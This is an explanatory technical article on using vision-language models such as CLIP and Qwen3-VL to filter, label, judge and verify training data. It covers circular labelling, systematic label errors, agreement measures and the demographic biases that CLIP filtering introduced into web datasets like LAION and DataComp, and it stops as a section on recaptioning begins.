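# Vision-language models as reviewers and labellers of training data, and the risk of circular datasets

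## How models are used to check and label training data

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes both images and text as input. Most people know VLMs as assistants that answer questions about a photograph or read a scanned page, but developers also use them to build training datasets for other models. A VLM can do tasks that people mostly used to do, such as removing bad images from a web crawl, writing captions for the good ones, checking labels that another model proposed, and grading the finished system's answers.

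Later models train on these labels, so they learn the labelling model's errors. If the labelling model labels scooters as bicycles, the new model learns to do the same, and its answers will be scored as correct on a test whose answers came from the same labelling model. *Circular labelling* means training or testing a model on its own labels, or on those of a model with which it shares data, weights or outputs. It isn't always harmful. The harm depends mostly on which errors the labelling model makes and whether anything outside the loop can catch them.

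### CLIP and models that write

Two families of model do this work. The older one begins with OpenAI's *CLIP*, which the company released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks: one turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. In training, CLIP received an image together with 32,768 text snippets from the web, only one of which had come with that image. Training adjusted both networks so that the right snippet's vector lay closer to the image's vector than the others did. Afterwards anyone can compare an image vector u with a text vector v by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the *CLIP score*:

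CLIP score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A high CLIP score means that the text resembles what usually accompanies such an image on the web, which doesn't guarantee that it describes the image accurately. OpenAI found CLIP only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects, so "two hens" and "three hens" may get about the same score for the same photograph. CLIP also returns only a score, so it can't identify the fault in a caption or write a better one.

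A generative VLM writes text. Qwen3-VL, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the usual design, described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of features, and a small network merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, a unit that a language model can process alongside words. The language model takes these tokens and a written instruction and produces an answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The answer is therefore a likely continuation, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) warns may not be a correct label.

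Some caption-writing models contain a CLIP-like vision encoder. Qwen3-VL's encoder started out as SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like model, and Google's Gemma 3 also uses a SigLIP encoder. A CLIP-like filter and a caption-writing model may therefore process an image with nearly identical networks and miss the same details. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tested both families on 953 pairs of images that differ in a single object (a man feeds a giraffe in one, an elephant in the other), with captions that differ in one keyword. A model succeeded on an example only if it made every match correctly. In English, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL succeeded on 72% of examples and the SigLIP 2 models on 68–72%. In Azerbaijani, Qwen3-VL fell to 50% and the SigLIP 2 models to 34–43%. Most models also preferred a wrong English caption to a correct one in another language, and a dataset builder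 who relied on them would bring that bias into the dataset.

### Four jobs

Suppose a web crawl returns a sharp photograph of two brown hens on a kitchen table, with the caption "DSC_0412 best weekend ever".

A *filter* decides whether the photograph and its caption stay in the dataset. CLIP gives the pair a score below the developer's cut-off, so the filter removes it. The caption caused the low score, and nothing was wrong with the photograph.

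A *labeller* produces the annotation, which may be a caption, a class, a box round an object, an outline or an answer to a question. Here a generative VLM writes the caption "Two brown hens stand on a wooden kitchen table", and the photograph stays in the dataset. The Qwen Team did this on a large scale by tuning an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to write a fuller caption for each web image from the image and its original text. Labels like these, which are predicted by a model and treated as true in training, are called *pseudo-labels*.

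A *judge* scores or ranks outputs. It might give three candidate captions different scores, with 5 for the one about two hens, 3 for "a bird indoors" and 1 for "three hens and a cat", and the developer keeps the best. Judges also mark tests. *SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) asked VLMs to describe faults in satellite and aerial images, then used a language model called Prometheus to compare each description with a reference text and give it 0, 1 or 2 points each for completeness, correctness and faithfulness.

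A *verifier* accepts or rejects one proposed label, such as a box round a bird with the word "hen". Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning*, built one that estimates the probability that a box is defective and returns doubtful boxes to a person. On flowcharts, the 1% of boxes that it ranked as most suspect held about 2.9 times as many real errors as a random 1% would. To train it, the team used existing annotations as good examples and made bad ones by shifting the boxes or swapping in a random wrong class. This method limits what the verifier can catch, because any mistake that people and models had both accepted was used as a good example.

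The jobs are roles, and one generative VLM can fill all four with a change of instructions.

### Why models took over

According to OpenAI, ImageNet, the dataset behind much of the image recognition of the 2010s, needed more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images. Web datasets are now far larger. One person would need 63 years without sleep to look at two billion image-text pairs for one second each.

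Models can label videos much faster than people. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when TikTok labels videos that may break its rules, a person takes 35 to 80 seconds per video and a model takes 1.5 to 30 seconds, depending on the set-up. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day. At those speeds, a day's videos would take people roughly 2,000 to 4,500 working hours and a model roughly 80 to 1,700 hours of processing. The company's bill for human annotation had reached tens of millions of dollars a month.

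TikTok still uses human annotators, even though models label videos faster. Its system accepts a model's label only when the model's confidence is high and sends the rest to annotators. This reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions. The best configuration labelled 96% of poor-quality videos correctly, but only 78% for clickbait. Chen and colleagues also report that human labels have low consistency, and that guidelines change so often that annotators need new training about once a month.

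### How the loop closes

Labelling is most directly circular when a model labels its own training data. If the model trains on exactly what it predicted, it learns only from its own guesses, so any gain must come from a correction or selection step. In the annotation tool that Zhang and colleagues built, a detector and a VLM propose labels for five images, a person corrects them, a verifier flags doubtful boxes for review, and the models retrain on everything collected so far. Over successive rounds, annotators came to accept nearly all of the detector's proposals on flowcharts and 77% on phone screenshots. The detector's accuracy on held-out images also rose, to 95% on flowcharts and 64% on screenshots. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the acceptance rates, since a tired annotator may accept a box that merely looks plausible. Without such corrections, many rounds of self-labelling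 can end in *model collapse*, the loss of rare cases and accuracy.

In another arrangement, a stronger *teacher* model labels data for a *student*. TikTok's large models run offline and produce training labels for the small, fast models that screen live uploads. The student can learn to do things that only the teacher could do before, but it also learns the teacher's mistakes because it can't distinguish them from correct labels. The teacher may be an earlier model from the same family as the student. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team prepared 30 million text-recognition images without human annotation. Specialised reading models labelled the images, and Qwen2.5-VL then refined the labels.

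A dataset can become circular through filtering alone, without a model writing any labels, if the model that filters the data is related to the model trained on it. LAION-2B, an open collection of two billion image-text pairs, contains only pairs that passed a filter built on OpenAI's CLIP. Other researchers then trained OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on that collection. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that this ties OpenCLIP closely to CLIP. The captions came from the web, but OpenCLIP never saw the pairs that CLIP had scored low. Such gaps are hard to notice from the dataset alone because the filter has removed the pairs that would reveal them.

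The last arrangement, in which the same model labels both the training data and the test data, is the most deceptive. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) contains the general argument, which is older than VLMs. When one mechanism labels a whole dataset, the same systematic errors run through all of it, and high accuracy on the held-out part may only mean that the new model has learned those errors. Splitting the data into training and test sets, the standard safeguard against overestimating a model's accuracy, does not expose them.

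Benchmark builders try to break this link, with partial success. For *SenseBench*, GPT-5.2 wrote the reference descriptions and people checked them. Zhong and colleagues chose a judge with a different architecture so that it wouldn't favour text like its own. But one of the models tested was GPT-5.4, which comes from the same developer as GPT-5.2, and an independent judge can't remove that connection. It helps that people checked the descriptions and that the researchers knew what many of the image faults were, having added them themselves.

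### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two labellers classify the same 10,000 street photographs: 4,000 of cars, 3,000 of bicycles, 2,000 of buses and 1,000 of scooters. Labeller A has a 10% chance of mislabelling any photograph, whatever it shows, and is equally likely to pick each of the three wrong classes. Labeller B gets every car, bicycle and bus right but labels every scooter "bicycle". Both make about 1,000 errors, so both are about 90% accurate.

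A labels about 900 of the 1,000 scooters correctly and gives each wrong label to about 33. A model that learns the most common label for each sort of image therefore learns the right one. If the dataset held only three or four scooters, a wrong label could be the most common by chance, but more data would fix this. With 100,000 scooters, the share labelled correctly would be very close to 90%. B labels every scooter wrongly, however many there are, so more data from B only makes the new model more confident that a scooter is a bicycle. A model trained on A's labels can approach perfect accuracy, while one trained on B's stays at 90% overall and gets every scooter wrong.

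Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, worked out the mathematics for an ideal classifier, which in effect has unlimited data. Let m* be the true probability that an image belongs to a given class, c the number of classes, and ε the share of labels that are wrong at random. The faulty labels then suggest the probability

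m = m* × (1 − cε/(c − 1)) + ε/(c − 1)

Every class's probability shrinks by the same factor and gains the same constant, so the most probable class stays the same until the error rate ε reaches (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. That limit is 75% for the four street classes and 90% for ten classes. If all the errors in a class go to one wrong class, the limit drops to 50%. Labeller B far exceeds this limit for scooters, with an error rate of 100%, even though its overall error rate is only 10%.

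Errors can also depend on what the individual image looks like. Oyen and colleagues tested several such error patterns on synthetic data with a small neural network. The most harmful pattern mislabelled the clearest members of a class, those farthest from the boundary with another class, and accuracy fell markedly when only 10 or 20% of labels were wrong. A *systematic error* is one that recurs for the same kind of example and so does not average out.

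An example close to labeller B appeared in real driving footage. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) used vision-language detectors to draw boxes on four public datasets, then compared small detectors trained on those boxes with detectors trained on human boxes. Several of the researchers work for Voxel51, a data-software vendor, and their overall result favours automatic labels. On common web objects, one small detector had an average precision (where 1 is perfect) of 0.768 with model labels and 0.817 with human ones. On the driving data, however, the class "rider" scored 0.313 with human labels, 0.000 with labels from two of the three labelling models at every confidence setting reported, and no more than 0.044 with labels from the third. Some of the labelling models had labelled no riders in the 70,000 training images, perhaps because the bare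 word "rider" is ambiguous. They would presumably have missed riders in another 70,000 images if given the same instruction. The team suggests using a more descriptive class name, which would address this possible cause.

Voting among labellers has the same limit. If three labellers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues decided against adding a second or third model labeller at TikTok because it usually returned the same label as the first. The method in *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025) has several VLMs label each image and sends selected disagreements to people. This is a sensible use of limited human time. But in one of the paper's examples, a VLM's most confident label for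 a gramophone was "crocodile head", and if every model in the group made that mistake, there would be no disagreement to send to a person.

### Measuring agreement

To find such errors, someone has to compare model labels with *human reference labels*, which people make and keep out of training. The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of examples on which the model and people give the same answer. This measure is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

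Suppose people have inspected 1,000 images and found 50 defective. A judge that always answers "fine" agrees with them on 950 images, or 95%, without ever detecting a defect. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the judge and people kept their overall rates of each answer but answered independently of each other. People answer "fine" 95% of the time and this judge always does, so p_e = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Since p_o is also 0.95, kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.

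A judge that catches 30 of the 50 defects and wrongly flags 20 good images agrees with people on 30 + 930 = 960 images. The judge and the people each label 5% of the images "defective", so p_e = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905.

| Judge | Defects caught | Good images flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "fine" | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | 0 |
| Looks for defects | 30 of 50 | 20 of 950 | 96% | 0.58 |

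Kappa distinguishes the useless judge from the useful one, which raw agreement barely does. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Real judges' kappa values vary widely depending on the task.

Kappa can also compare two models, which helps in deciding whether to add a second labeller. Manea and colleagues used it to see whether models fail on the same examples. A kappa of 0 means that the models' failures overlap as much as they would by chance. Manea and colleagues read it as failure on completely different examples, which isn't quite right, because two models that each fail on 10% of examples, and never on the same one, have a kappa of about −0.11.

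A measure of agreement between a model and human annotators is only as reliable as the human labels. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide how much agreement they need before they start, and to measure how well people agree with each other. If trained annotators reach only moderate agreement on a task, near-perfect agreement from a model is not a realistic target. Fang and colleagues also allow a strong model, preferably not the one being tested, to draft the reference labels for people to verify. This saves money, but the comparison needs independent human opinions, and the people verifying the labels are shown a model's answer.

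## How CLIP filtering changed a web dataset

Nobody has human reference labels for billions of web images, so dataset builders seldom compare a CLIP filter's decisions with people's. Instead they train a new model on the image-text pairs the filter kept and measure its accuracy on standard tests. CLIP filters do well by this measure, and most large open image-text datasets use one. But builders learn little from a good test result about which images the filter removed.

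### The filter in LAION and DataComp

The data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many images on those pages have *alt text*, which screen readers read aloud to blind users and search engines use to index the image. Some website owners write careful descriptions, while others write keywords for search engines or leave a file name. A CLIP filter turns each image and its alt text into vectors, computes their CLIP score, and discards pairs that score below a fixed threshold.

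The threshold has no natural value, and a threshold for one version of CLIP doesn't carry over to another. On one large pool of web images, keeping the top 30% requires a threshold of 0.281 with ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14. An image-text pair that scored 0.26 with both would be removed using ViT-B/32 but kept using ViT-L/14.

LAION, a non-profit organisation, made this the usual method. OpenAI had released CLIP but not the 400 million pairs it was trained on, so Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) published *LAION-400M*, an open substitute of the same size that kept pairs with a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.3. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) followed with the much larger *LAION-5B*. They dropped very short texts and very small files, then scored the remaining pairs with CLIP's ViT-B/32 model, because OpenAI hadn't yet released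 its larger models when they began. English pairs needed a score of 0.28, while pairs in other languages were scored with a multilingual version of CLIP and needed 0.26. The filter removed about 90% of 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English text.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after an investigation found links to suspected child sexual abuse images. The cleaned version has about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes the LAION datasets as the most common choice for researchers reproducing CLIP.

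Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, turned the choice of filter into a contest. Most benchmarks fix the dataset and let researchers change the model. DataComp fixes the model, the training code and the computing budget, and lets researchers change the dataset. They start from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, and choose which pairs to keep. The organisers' code then trains a new CLIP model on those pairs and runs it on 38 tests. One of the tests is ImageNet, where the model has to put each photograph into one of 1,000 classes. For the full pool, the organisers' own filters gave these results:

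| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 0.621 |
| LAION's rule for English pairs | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 0.636 |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 0.650 |
| Top 30%, and image resembles ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 0.663 |

All four models processed 12.8 billion examples in training, so the models with fewer pairs trained on them several times. When Gadre and colleagues kept pairs at random, smaller subsets always gave worse models. The gain therefore comes from which pairs the filter keeps. Keeping about 30% worked best.

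The last row needs some caution, because a dataset selected to resemble ImageNet should do well on ImageNet. The average over all 38 tests rose too, though by less. This last selection became the published DataComp-1B dataset, and the model trained on it beat OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet with the same training compute. ViT-L/14 had itself filtered the data, so a model can evidently select training data for a successor more accurate than itself.

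### Which pairs pass

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined what such a filter removes. They took the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, and repeated DataComp's filtering with ViT-L/14 and a threshold of 0.243. This kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million pairs. They then compared groups by *pass rate*, the share of a group's pairs that the filter kept.

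The filter kept English texts much more often than others. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, a language detector classed 35.5% of the texts as English, and 48% of those passed. Since the filter keeps 30% of pairs overall, only about 20% of the remaining texts can have passed. English would then grow from 35.5% of the pool to about 57% of the filtered dataset. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, and texts in languages rarer in the pool tended to pass less often.

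OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so its preference for English is unsurprising. Hong and colleagues extend their finding to the non-English part of LAION-5B, which is doubtful because LAION scored those texts with a multilingual CLIP. The audit didn't test that model, which may have its own biases.

Pass rates followed a similar pattern by region. The team located websites by the country code in their addresses and by the location of their servers. By both methods, Western countries had the highest pass rates and non-Western countries had most of the lowest. Language probably explains part of this gap. Among English texts alone, the gap was smaller and some non-Western countries had high pass rates.

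The team also searched the texts for words that name a social group. Texts with "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed much less often than texts with other identity words. Texts with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time. That is twice the overall rate, but the fairer comparison is with English text, which passed 48% of the time. The researchers left out "black" and "white" because these words mostly described clothes.

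Pass rates also depended on which words appeared together. Texts with "technology" or "career" passed more often alongside words for men than alongside words for women, and the reverse held for "queen" and "valentines". CLIP gives typical web text higher scores, so an accurate description of an unusual scene can score lower than a stereotyped one. Some of the combinations are rare, though. The team reported any pair of identity words, such as "Asian" with "Christian", that occurred at least ten times, and a pass rate based on only ten texts is very unreliable.

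### The growing surplus of men

To study the images themselves, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, on 100,000 pictures. About 11,000 contained exactly one face. Among these, the images Rekognition classed as male outnumbered those it classed as female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The share of images that passed the filter was about 3.8 percentage points higher for the male group than for the female group.

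These three figures are enough to recover both pass rates. Filtering multiplies the ratio of male to female images by the ratio of their pass rates:

1.421 × (male pass rate / female pass rate) = 1.639

The male pass rate must therefore be about 1.153 times the female one. If the rates differ by 0.038, the female pass rate is 0.038 / 0.153, or about 24.8%, and the male pass rate is about 28.6%. In a set of 11,000 images, about 1,126 of 4,544 female images and about 1,845 of 6,456 male images would then pass, which is again a male surplus of 63.9%.

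The surplus makes the change look larger than other measures do. Measured as women's share of the images, the same change is a fall from 41.3% to 37.9%. That is still too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, and filtering a dataset of billions of pairs this way would remove a great many pictures of women.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern *exclusion amplification*. A group that is already under-represented in the raw data also passes the filter at a lower rate, so filtering widens the gap. A filter can be unfair without amplifying exclusion. For example, if the CLIP filter had removed more images of men, it would have narrowed the gap in this sample.

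To check Rekognition's gender labels, the team classified the same faces with CLIP's vectors. They compared each face with photographs of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race, and kept only the faces whose nearest matches all had the same gender. Of these, 608 of 2,444 female images (24.9%) and 847 of 3,070 male images (27.6%) passed the filter, so the surplus of male over female images rose from 25.6% before filtering to 39.3% after. The two methods gave the same gender for 95.4% of the faces. This supports the gender labels, but both methods used the same sample of faces.

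Exclusion amplification did not hold for every group. Faces whose CLIP vectors were closest to those for white people made up 66.8% of the images, yet they passed the filter less often than faces in the Latino and Black groups. Only the Asian group had a lower pass rate. Among people under 20, images of females were both more common than images of males and more likely to pass, which fits the definition of exclusion amplification, but with boys as the excluded group. The pattern reversed above age 20.

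All of these group labels are software estimates. Rekognition infers gender from appearance and has only two categories, and the CLIP method labelled only 65% of Latina women correctly when the team tested it on photographs with known answers. The audit also does not show that the filter removed images because of the people in them. Images of one group may come more often from websites with careful alt text, in which case a filter that measured how well text matches an image without bias would still keep more of them.

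The pass rates for different types of website make this plausible. Stock-photo sites had the highest rate, 20 percentage points above the next category, and they need accurate descriptions to sell their pictures. But whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered dataset can't learn from the missing images. Hong and colleagues didn't train such a model, so the size of any harm to later models is unknown.

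They also suggest a partly circular explanation, that CLIP may give higher scores to whatever was common in its own training data, so that a filtered dataset comes to resemble that data. OpenAI never released the data, so nobody outside the company can check this.

### OpenAI's reweighting remedy

OpenAI had met a similar problem with a different sort of filter in 2022, while preparing data for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from text. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained image classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures, starting with a few hundred examples of each kind and then asking people to label difficult cases. OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly all harmful images, even though this caused many false alarms. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were neither violent nor sexual.

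To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. The company then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected two causes. The web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased.

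Its remedy was to weight the remaining images differently in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The result is two-thirds cats. If every remaining dog counts twice, cats and dogs again have equal weight in training.

OpenAI did this without naming the groups in advance. It trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each, and gave each image x the weight

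w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being "unfiltered", the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The filter has made images like this four times rarer, so each remaining one counts four times.

The classifier must not be too accurate. The filtered dataset is the unfiltered one with some images removed, so a perfect classifier would identify every remaining image as one the filter had kept, give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad kinds of image but couldn't reproduce the filter's exact decisions. The correction also depends on CLIP, and it can restore the balance only between kinds of image that this classifier can tell apart.

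After reweighting, the two word frequencies differed from those in the unfiltered data by only about 1% each, in opposite directions. The filtered model's pictures also came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the problem. But reweighting was meant to match the unfiltered dataset, including whatever bias it already had. It also can't bring back a kind of image that the filter removed entirely, and a heavily weighted group still contains only the few examples that survived.

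OpenAI relaxed its filters for the next version of the generator. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this gave the company more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. When the bias comes from a filter wrongly removing images, relaxing the filter is the more direct fix because it keeps those images instead of repeating similar ones.

### Why a better classifier can be a worse filter

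Replacing CLIP with a newer, more accurate model to avoid its faults often doesn't produce a better dataset for training the next model. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2024) filtered the same 128 million pairs with many CLIP-type models and trained a new model on each selection. They found no correlation between a filter's own ImageNet accuracy and that of the model trained on its selection. One filter with about 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP selected data just as well.

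The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. The team began with 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean web dataset, replaced increasing shares of them with raw pairs from Common Crawl, and trained a filter on each mixture. As the share of raw pairs grew, the filters' own ImageNet accuracy declined gradually. Their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as the mixture included a small share of raw pairs, and the data they selected was then only slightly better than unfiltered data.

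This is probably because classifying and filtering use the score differently. To classify a photograph of a hen, CLIP compares it with 1,000 class names, and it is right if "hen" scores highest, whether that score is 0.2 or 0.3. A filter compares each pair's score with the same fixed threshold, so it removes an image captioned with a file name only if the pair scores below that threshold. A model that learned from many images captioned with file names and slogans may give such pairs fairly high scores and still rank "hen" first among the class names. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism.

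Small, clean training sets can therefore produce good filters. A model trained on data selected by a CLIP model, itself trained only on Conceptual 12M, reached 28.9% accuracy on ImageNet. With the same pool and training procedure, Gadre and colleagues had reached 27.3% using OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as the filter, although OpenAI had trained it on over 30 times as many pairs. Fang, Jose and colleagues also tried filters that checked only whether an image resembled those in a clean dataset, not whether it matched its text. These did worse than the CLIP filter in every case.

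The best filter started from OpenAI's weights and was trained on 357 million pairs with captions that people had verified. It was then tuned on ImageNet and two collections of captioned photographs. A ViT-L/14 trained on the resulting dataset reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for one trained on DataComp-1B.

Part of this gain probably comes from tuning the filter towards the tests. In a smaller experiment, the tuning step raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, but the average over all 38 tests rose only from 0.550 to 0.560. Starting from OpenAI's CLIP weights mattered less. Without them, ImageNet accuracy was 67.4% and the average was 0.548. The method does need a large set of captions that people have checked, which most dataset builders don't have.

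### Scoring models that disagree

Fang, Jose and colleagues compared filters by their results. *Mixture-of-Scores*, a 2025 study by Wu, Tan and colleagues, looked at individual pairs and found that scoring models often rate the same pair differently. The team scored a dataset of about three million pairs in 18 ways, using versions of CLIP and of three related model families, and ranked the pairs by each score. With ranks scaled from 1 to 100, the standard deviation of a pair's 18 ranks ranged from 4 to 46. A standard deviation near 46 means that some models ranked the pair near the top of the dataset and others near the bottom.

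Almost no pair was on all 18 models' removal lists, even when each list contained the lowest-ranked half of the dataset. This small overlap can exaggerate how much the models disagree, because a pair is excluded if just one model ranks it above the cutoff, so the differences in rank are better evidence of disagreement.

Different models' scores were most similar for very good and very bad image-text pairs, and varied more for crowded scenes and rare objects. Whether a rare object stays in the dataset may therefore depend on which scoring model the builder chose. Filtering with CLIP scores produced better models for fine-grained recognition, while filtering with scores from BLIP, a family of models that also learn to write captions, produced better models for matching photographs with captions. Larger scoring models weren't reliably better. Newer filters prompt a generative VLM to rate each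 example, which gives builders more scores to choose from.

Wu and colleagues combine the 18 scores into a weighted average. The closer a score is to the others for the same pair, the more weight it gets, and the weights become more even when the models disagree strongly. The table compares models trained on data filtered in different ways. The second results column shows the share of photographs for which the model ranked a correct caption first.

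| Filter | ImageNet accuracy | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| Single score, average of 18 | 14.3% | 22.3% |
| Plain average of the 18 scores | 14.5% | 22.7% |
| Weighted combination | 15.6% | 24.3% |

The combined score also correlated better with human ratings than any single score did. This is one of the few direct comparisons between such filters and people, but it covers only 100 pairs. The method is weaker on rare objects, where the models disagree most. If only one of the 18 models recognises the object, its correct score is the outlier and gets the least weight.

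### A model that filters its own data

All the filters described so far are separate from the model being trained. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model being trained to filter its own data. A CLIP model starts with random weights and first trains on the whole unfiltered dataset. It then scores every pair, and the top 30% count double in the next round of training, while the rest keep their normal weight. The model trains on this mixture, scores the whole dataset again, and repeats the cycle for eight rounds.

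Keeping all the data in the mixture is essential to the method. A pair can score low because its text is wrong or because the model hasn't yet learned what the text refers to, and early in training the score can't distinguish these cases. If the model discarded every low-scoring pair, it would never learn the difficult ones and would become more confident in what it had already learned. With the mixture, it still trains on difficult pairs and can move them into the favoured group later.

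The experiments used the 11.5 million pairs from the smallest CommonPool that were still online, and each model was trained on about 102 million examples, counting repeats.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0% | 19.0 |
| Only the top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 17.3 |
| All pairs, OpenAI's top 30% counted double | 9.8% | 19.6 |
| Self-filtering, top 30% counted double | 9.6% | 19.2 |
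| New model trained on the final self-filtered mixture | 9.9% | 19.7 |

Strict filtering did worst here, although it did best in DataComp, because of the length of training. The strictly filtered model went over its 3.4 million pairs about 30 times, and by then more variety would have helped it more than cleaner text. Self-filtering's small gains on ImageNet, 0.6 or 0.9 points, are clear because results varied by only about 0.1 points between repeated runs. The averages varied by about one point, which is more than the difference between self-filtering and no filtering.

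In a separate experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a series of models from scratch, each on the 30% of the data that the previous model ranked highest. The average rose from 13.5 to 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6 over four models. A single model given the same amount of training on all the data reached 18.4, so the series was a poor use of computing power. Still, the loop of filtering and training improved the models for several rounds without human labels or an outside model. The web texts came from outside the loop, which probably explains why the models didn't get worse.

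This result is compatible with the finding that accurate models can be poor filters, because Fang, Jose and colleagues compared models with different training data, whereas here the filters came from successive stages of training on the same pool. The result has considerable limits, most of which Nicolicioiu and colleagues state. They tested pools of only 12.8 million and 128 million pairs and didn't count the computing time for scoring, and a high CLIP score may not mean that a pair is useful.

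They also didn't examine which groups gained or lost weight, but the figures from Hong and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If 24.8% of female images and 28.6% of male images count double, the average weights are 1.248 and 1.286, and the male surplus would grow from 42.1% to about 46%, compared with 63.9% under strict filtering. If the pass rates were similar, counting favoured pairs double instead of discarding the rest would remove most of the amplification.

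### Bias in 194 models

The audit by Hong and colleagues covered only the dataset. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 public CLIP-type models trained on 24 datasets and measures how far they rely on misleading context. One test, UrbanCars, uses images of city and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model that relies on context will mistake a pickup truck on a city street for a city car. The score is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of car, background and object the model handles worst.

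Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of training data (0.41) than with model size (0.05). Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection with a gain of up to 25 percentage points, based on two datasets of similar size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7%, while models trained on a dataset the researchers class as unfiltered averaged 54.1%.

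Their other averages don't support such a large effect. DFNDR-2B adds to the data as well as filtering it. DFN-2B, which was made with Fang, Jose and colleagues' filter but without those additions, averaged 62.8%. DataComp-1B and an unfiltered sample of CommonPool both averaged 62.0%. These averages mix models of different designs, so they aren't conclusive, but they give little reason to think that filtering alone protects a model against misleading context.

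The same results show that models trained on the filtered data did not fully inherit the filter's reliance on context. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which LAION used to filter pairs with English text, had a worst-group accuracy of 29.6% on UrbanCars. Models of the same design reached 52.0% when trained on LAION-400M and 66.0% when trained on LAION's 2.3 billion English pairs. A new model can use the web text in the remaining pairs to learn distinctions that the filter handles badly. It can't learn from images that the filter removed, and UrbanCars doesn't measure the effect of removing them.

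## Captions written by models

In *recaptioning*, a model writes new captions for images, which lets dataset builders keep many photographs that a CLIP filter would discard. The new captions usually describe the images better than the old ones. But they often all come from one model, so its tendencies and errors recur throughout the dataset.

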